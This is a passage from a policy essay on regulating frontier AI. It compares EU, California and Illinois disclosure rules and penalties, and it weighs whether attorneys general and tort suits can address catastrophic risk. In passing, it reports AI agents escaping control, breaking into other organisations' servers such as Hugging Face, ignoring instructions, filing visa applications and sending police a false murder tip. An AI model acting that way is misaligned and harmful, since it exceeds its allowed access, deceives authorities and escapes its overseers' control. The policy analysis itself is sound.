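| What the company must disclose | Privacy notices to the public; data breaches to the regulator, normally within 72 hours | Nothing routinely, though investigators can demand records | Its safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | Its safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
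| Who enforces | Data protection authorities | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois goes further than the other two on inspection. Its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check fixes that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as those OpenAI made to its monitoring.

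The new laws address catastrophic risk, but their penalties are small. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, while the GDPR's 4% ceiling would allow a fine of about $16 billion for Alphabet. A developer could therefore be fined far more for mishandling email addresses under the GDPR than for failing to report an escaped agent under SB 53.

Still, the new laws can strengthen the old ones, because the safety frameworks they require give a state more statements to check for deception. When California sued OpenAI over its testing, it relied on its older laws even though SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months. It probably did so because a judge can order safer testing under the older laws, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines.

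None of the three laws sets up the kind of regulator Amodei wants, one that approves a frontier model before its developer can release it. The best argument for requiring more than disclosure is that a developer can publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and still release a dangerous model.

### Innovation and state overreach

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that a large company was seeking rules that suit it. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford testers and lawyers that a new competitor can't, and it already does some of what it proposes. According to Stanton, it waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model do research on improving future ones. It also delayed training its next model from November to January. But a proposal can benefit both Anthropic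 and the public, and Amodei's would also restrict Anthropic.

Sacks's charge doesn't apply to the state lawsuits, since no AI company wrote the laws behind them. The usual objection to these lawsuits is that 50 states will each make their own rules. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers most. He also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while people are still working out what good practice in AI is. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds that blocking state laws would leave a regulatory vacuum. Weil thinks liability should discourage a project only when its risks outweigh its benefits.

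The cases give the critics some support. The FTC's order against Rytr banned a small company from selling a product, even though there was no evidence that anyone had been deceived. Several attorneys general have also asked OpenAI for different things. Texas, for example, wants an expert to approve new models, while Florida does not. Conflicting court orders about one model would be a real problem for OpenAI. So far, though, the burden on frontier developers has been light, and no state appears to have won a court order against OpenAI.

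The federal government has also become less committed to a hands-off approach. In October Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose all known incidents of this kind and to help the organisations affected. Kahn calls this the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of the AI companies. After that order, it is hard to object in principle to a state demanding similar information.

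Some people who worry about innovation would accept more oversight in return for legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, supervised by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model, which could encourage developers to accept inspection. This protection would not cover OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack, because no customer was involved.

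A federal law is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to work on AI. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto any regulation they passed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. State attorneys general will probably have to keep using existing laws.

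### Preparing for AI that nobody can recall

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that controlling a few developers can be enough. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding attacks and accidents. They call this resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central. For cyberattacks, it would mean fixing software faster and keeping backups that attackers can't reach. For pathogens, it might mean watching for outbreaks and stockpiling vaccines.

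The cases support their starting point. Italians found ways around the ChatGPT ban within days, and no court order can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion during the July attack, and its defences would have been just as useful against agents belonging to a criminal gang.

But resilience is easier to achieve against some dangers than others. A company can restore its files after an attack, whereas a vaccine for a new pathogen takes months to produce even in a fast response. The public also shouldn't have to pay for all the defences while developers keep the profits from taking risks. Kapoor and colleagues, who do not reject regulation, say slowing change can provide valuable time, and they treat making the models themselves safer as one defence among several.

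Consumer-protection cases could improve resilience by uncovering information. If California's suit reveals how OpenAI's agents got past other organisations' security, those organisations can fix the weaknesses whether or not the state wins.

### Do skills and precedents carry over?

Investigative skills seem to carry over fairly well from present harms to catastrophic risks. The attorneys general who had spent months on cases about suicide and flattery quickly demanded records about escaped agents. Both kinds of case involve getting documents from an uncooperative company and comparing them with its public statements. California did not need machine-learning expertise to see why OpenAI's repeated losses of control mattered.

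There is less evidence that companies apply good practices from one problem to another. Irish pressure over public posts did not stop X from later training on data its agent had gathered about other people. If a company doesn't apply the same care to different kinds of personal data, privacy enforcement is unlikely to make it more careful about weapons.

Few existing precedents could apply to catastrophic risk, because most of the finished cases ended in settlements or, in Italy, were decided on jurisdiction. A ruling that dangerous testing can be a public nuisance would be far more useful, because a state could cite it against any developer before a disaster. But if a court ruled the other way, developers could cite that decision just as easily.

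### Are near misses common enough to act on?

Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare, because a developer that never expects to face punitive damages will ignore them. For loss of control, this worry has largely gone away in 2026, because OpenAI alone has reported more than 80 incidents, and Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own models.

Most of these incidents, however, may have done too little damage to support a lawsuit. Officials never processed the visa applications from Anthropic's agent, and the Philadelphia police treated its tip as spam. Anthropic seems to have found both incidents months later by searching old logs. Courts can't award punitive damages when nobody was injured, so Weil's system would miss many of the most informative failures. Attorneys general could still act on them, as could a regulator with an incident-reporting rule.

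Near misses with biological weapons are much harder to find. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen and then gives up in the laboratory leaves no victim and perhaps no evidence. The first case with a plaintiff might be the catastrophe itself. For this danger, testing before release is much more promising than any lawsuit.

Developers could also prevent the near miss without reducing the underlying risk. Tarn could block its agents from every government website. That would end the embarrassing visa applications, but the agents would be just as willing to ignore their instructions. To address this problem, Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also make the large one less likely. A court would need to understand the system well to apply that test.

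### Can attorneys general judge technical safeguards?

Attorneys general employ lawyers and investigators, but few have staff who could design a sandbox. They can hire experts, but Ramakrishnan warns that independent ones are scarce. Many people who test frontier models used to work for the developers, and some probably still own shares in them. Testing organisations also depend on developers for access to models, which gives them a reason not to testify against the developers.

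The states have partly avoided the problem by choosing questions that require little technical judgment. California can ask whether OpenAI did the monitoring it had advertised. Ramakrishnan suggests another shortcut for private negligence cases. A victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a person, such as breaking into another company's servers. This rule would also cover models used only inside a company, which product-liability law may not reach because nobody has sold them.

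A court has to make technical judgments when it decides what a developer must do next. If it orders the developer to "use adequate safeguards", the parties will argue about what is adequate, and a detailed order may be out of date within months. California can start from OpenAI's own new rules, but a state acting against a developer with no such rules would have to propose its own or ask the court to appoint an expert.

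A specialised regulator would face many of the same difficulties, since it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts. But it could employ them permanently, require access to unreleased models and update its rules without starting a new lawsuit. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see a test as it ran, whereas California's lawyers had to reconstruct one from redacted messages two months later.
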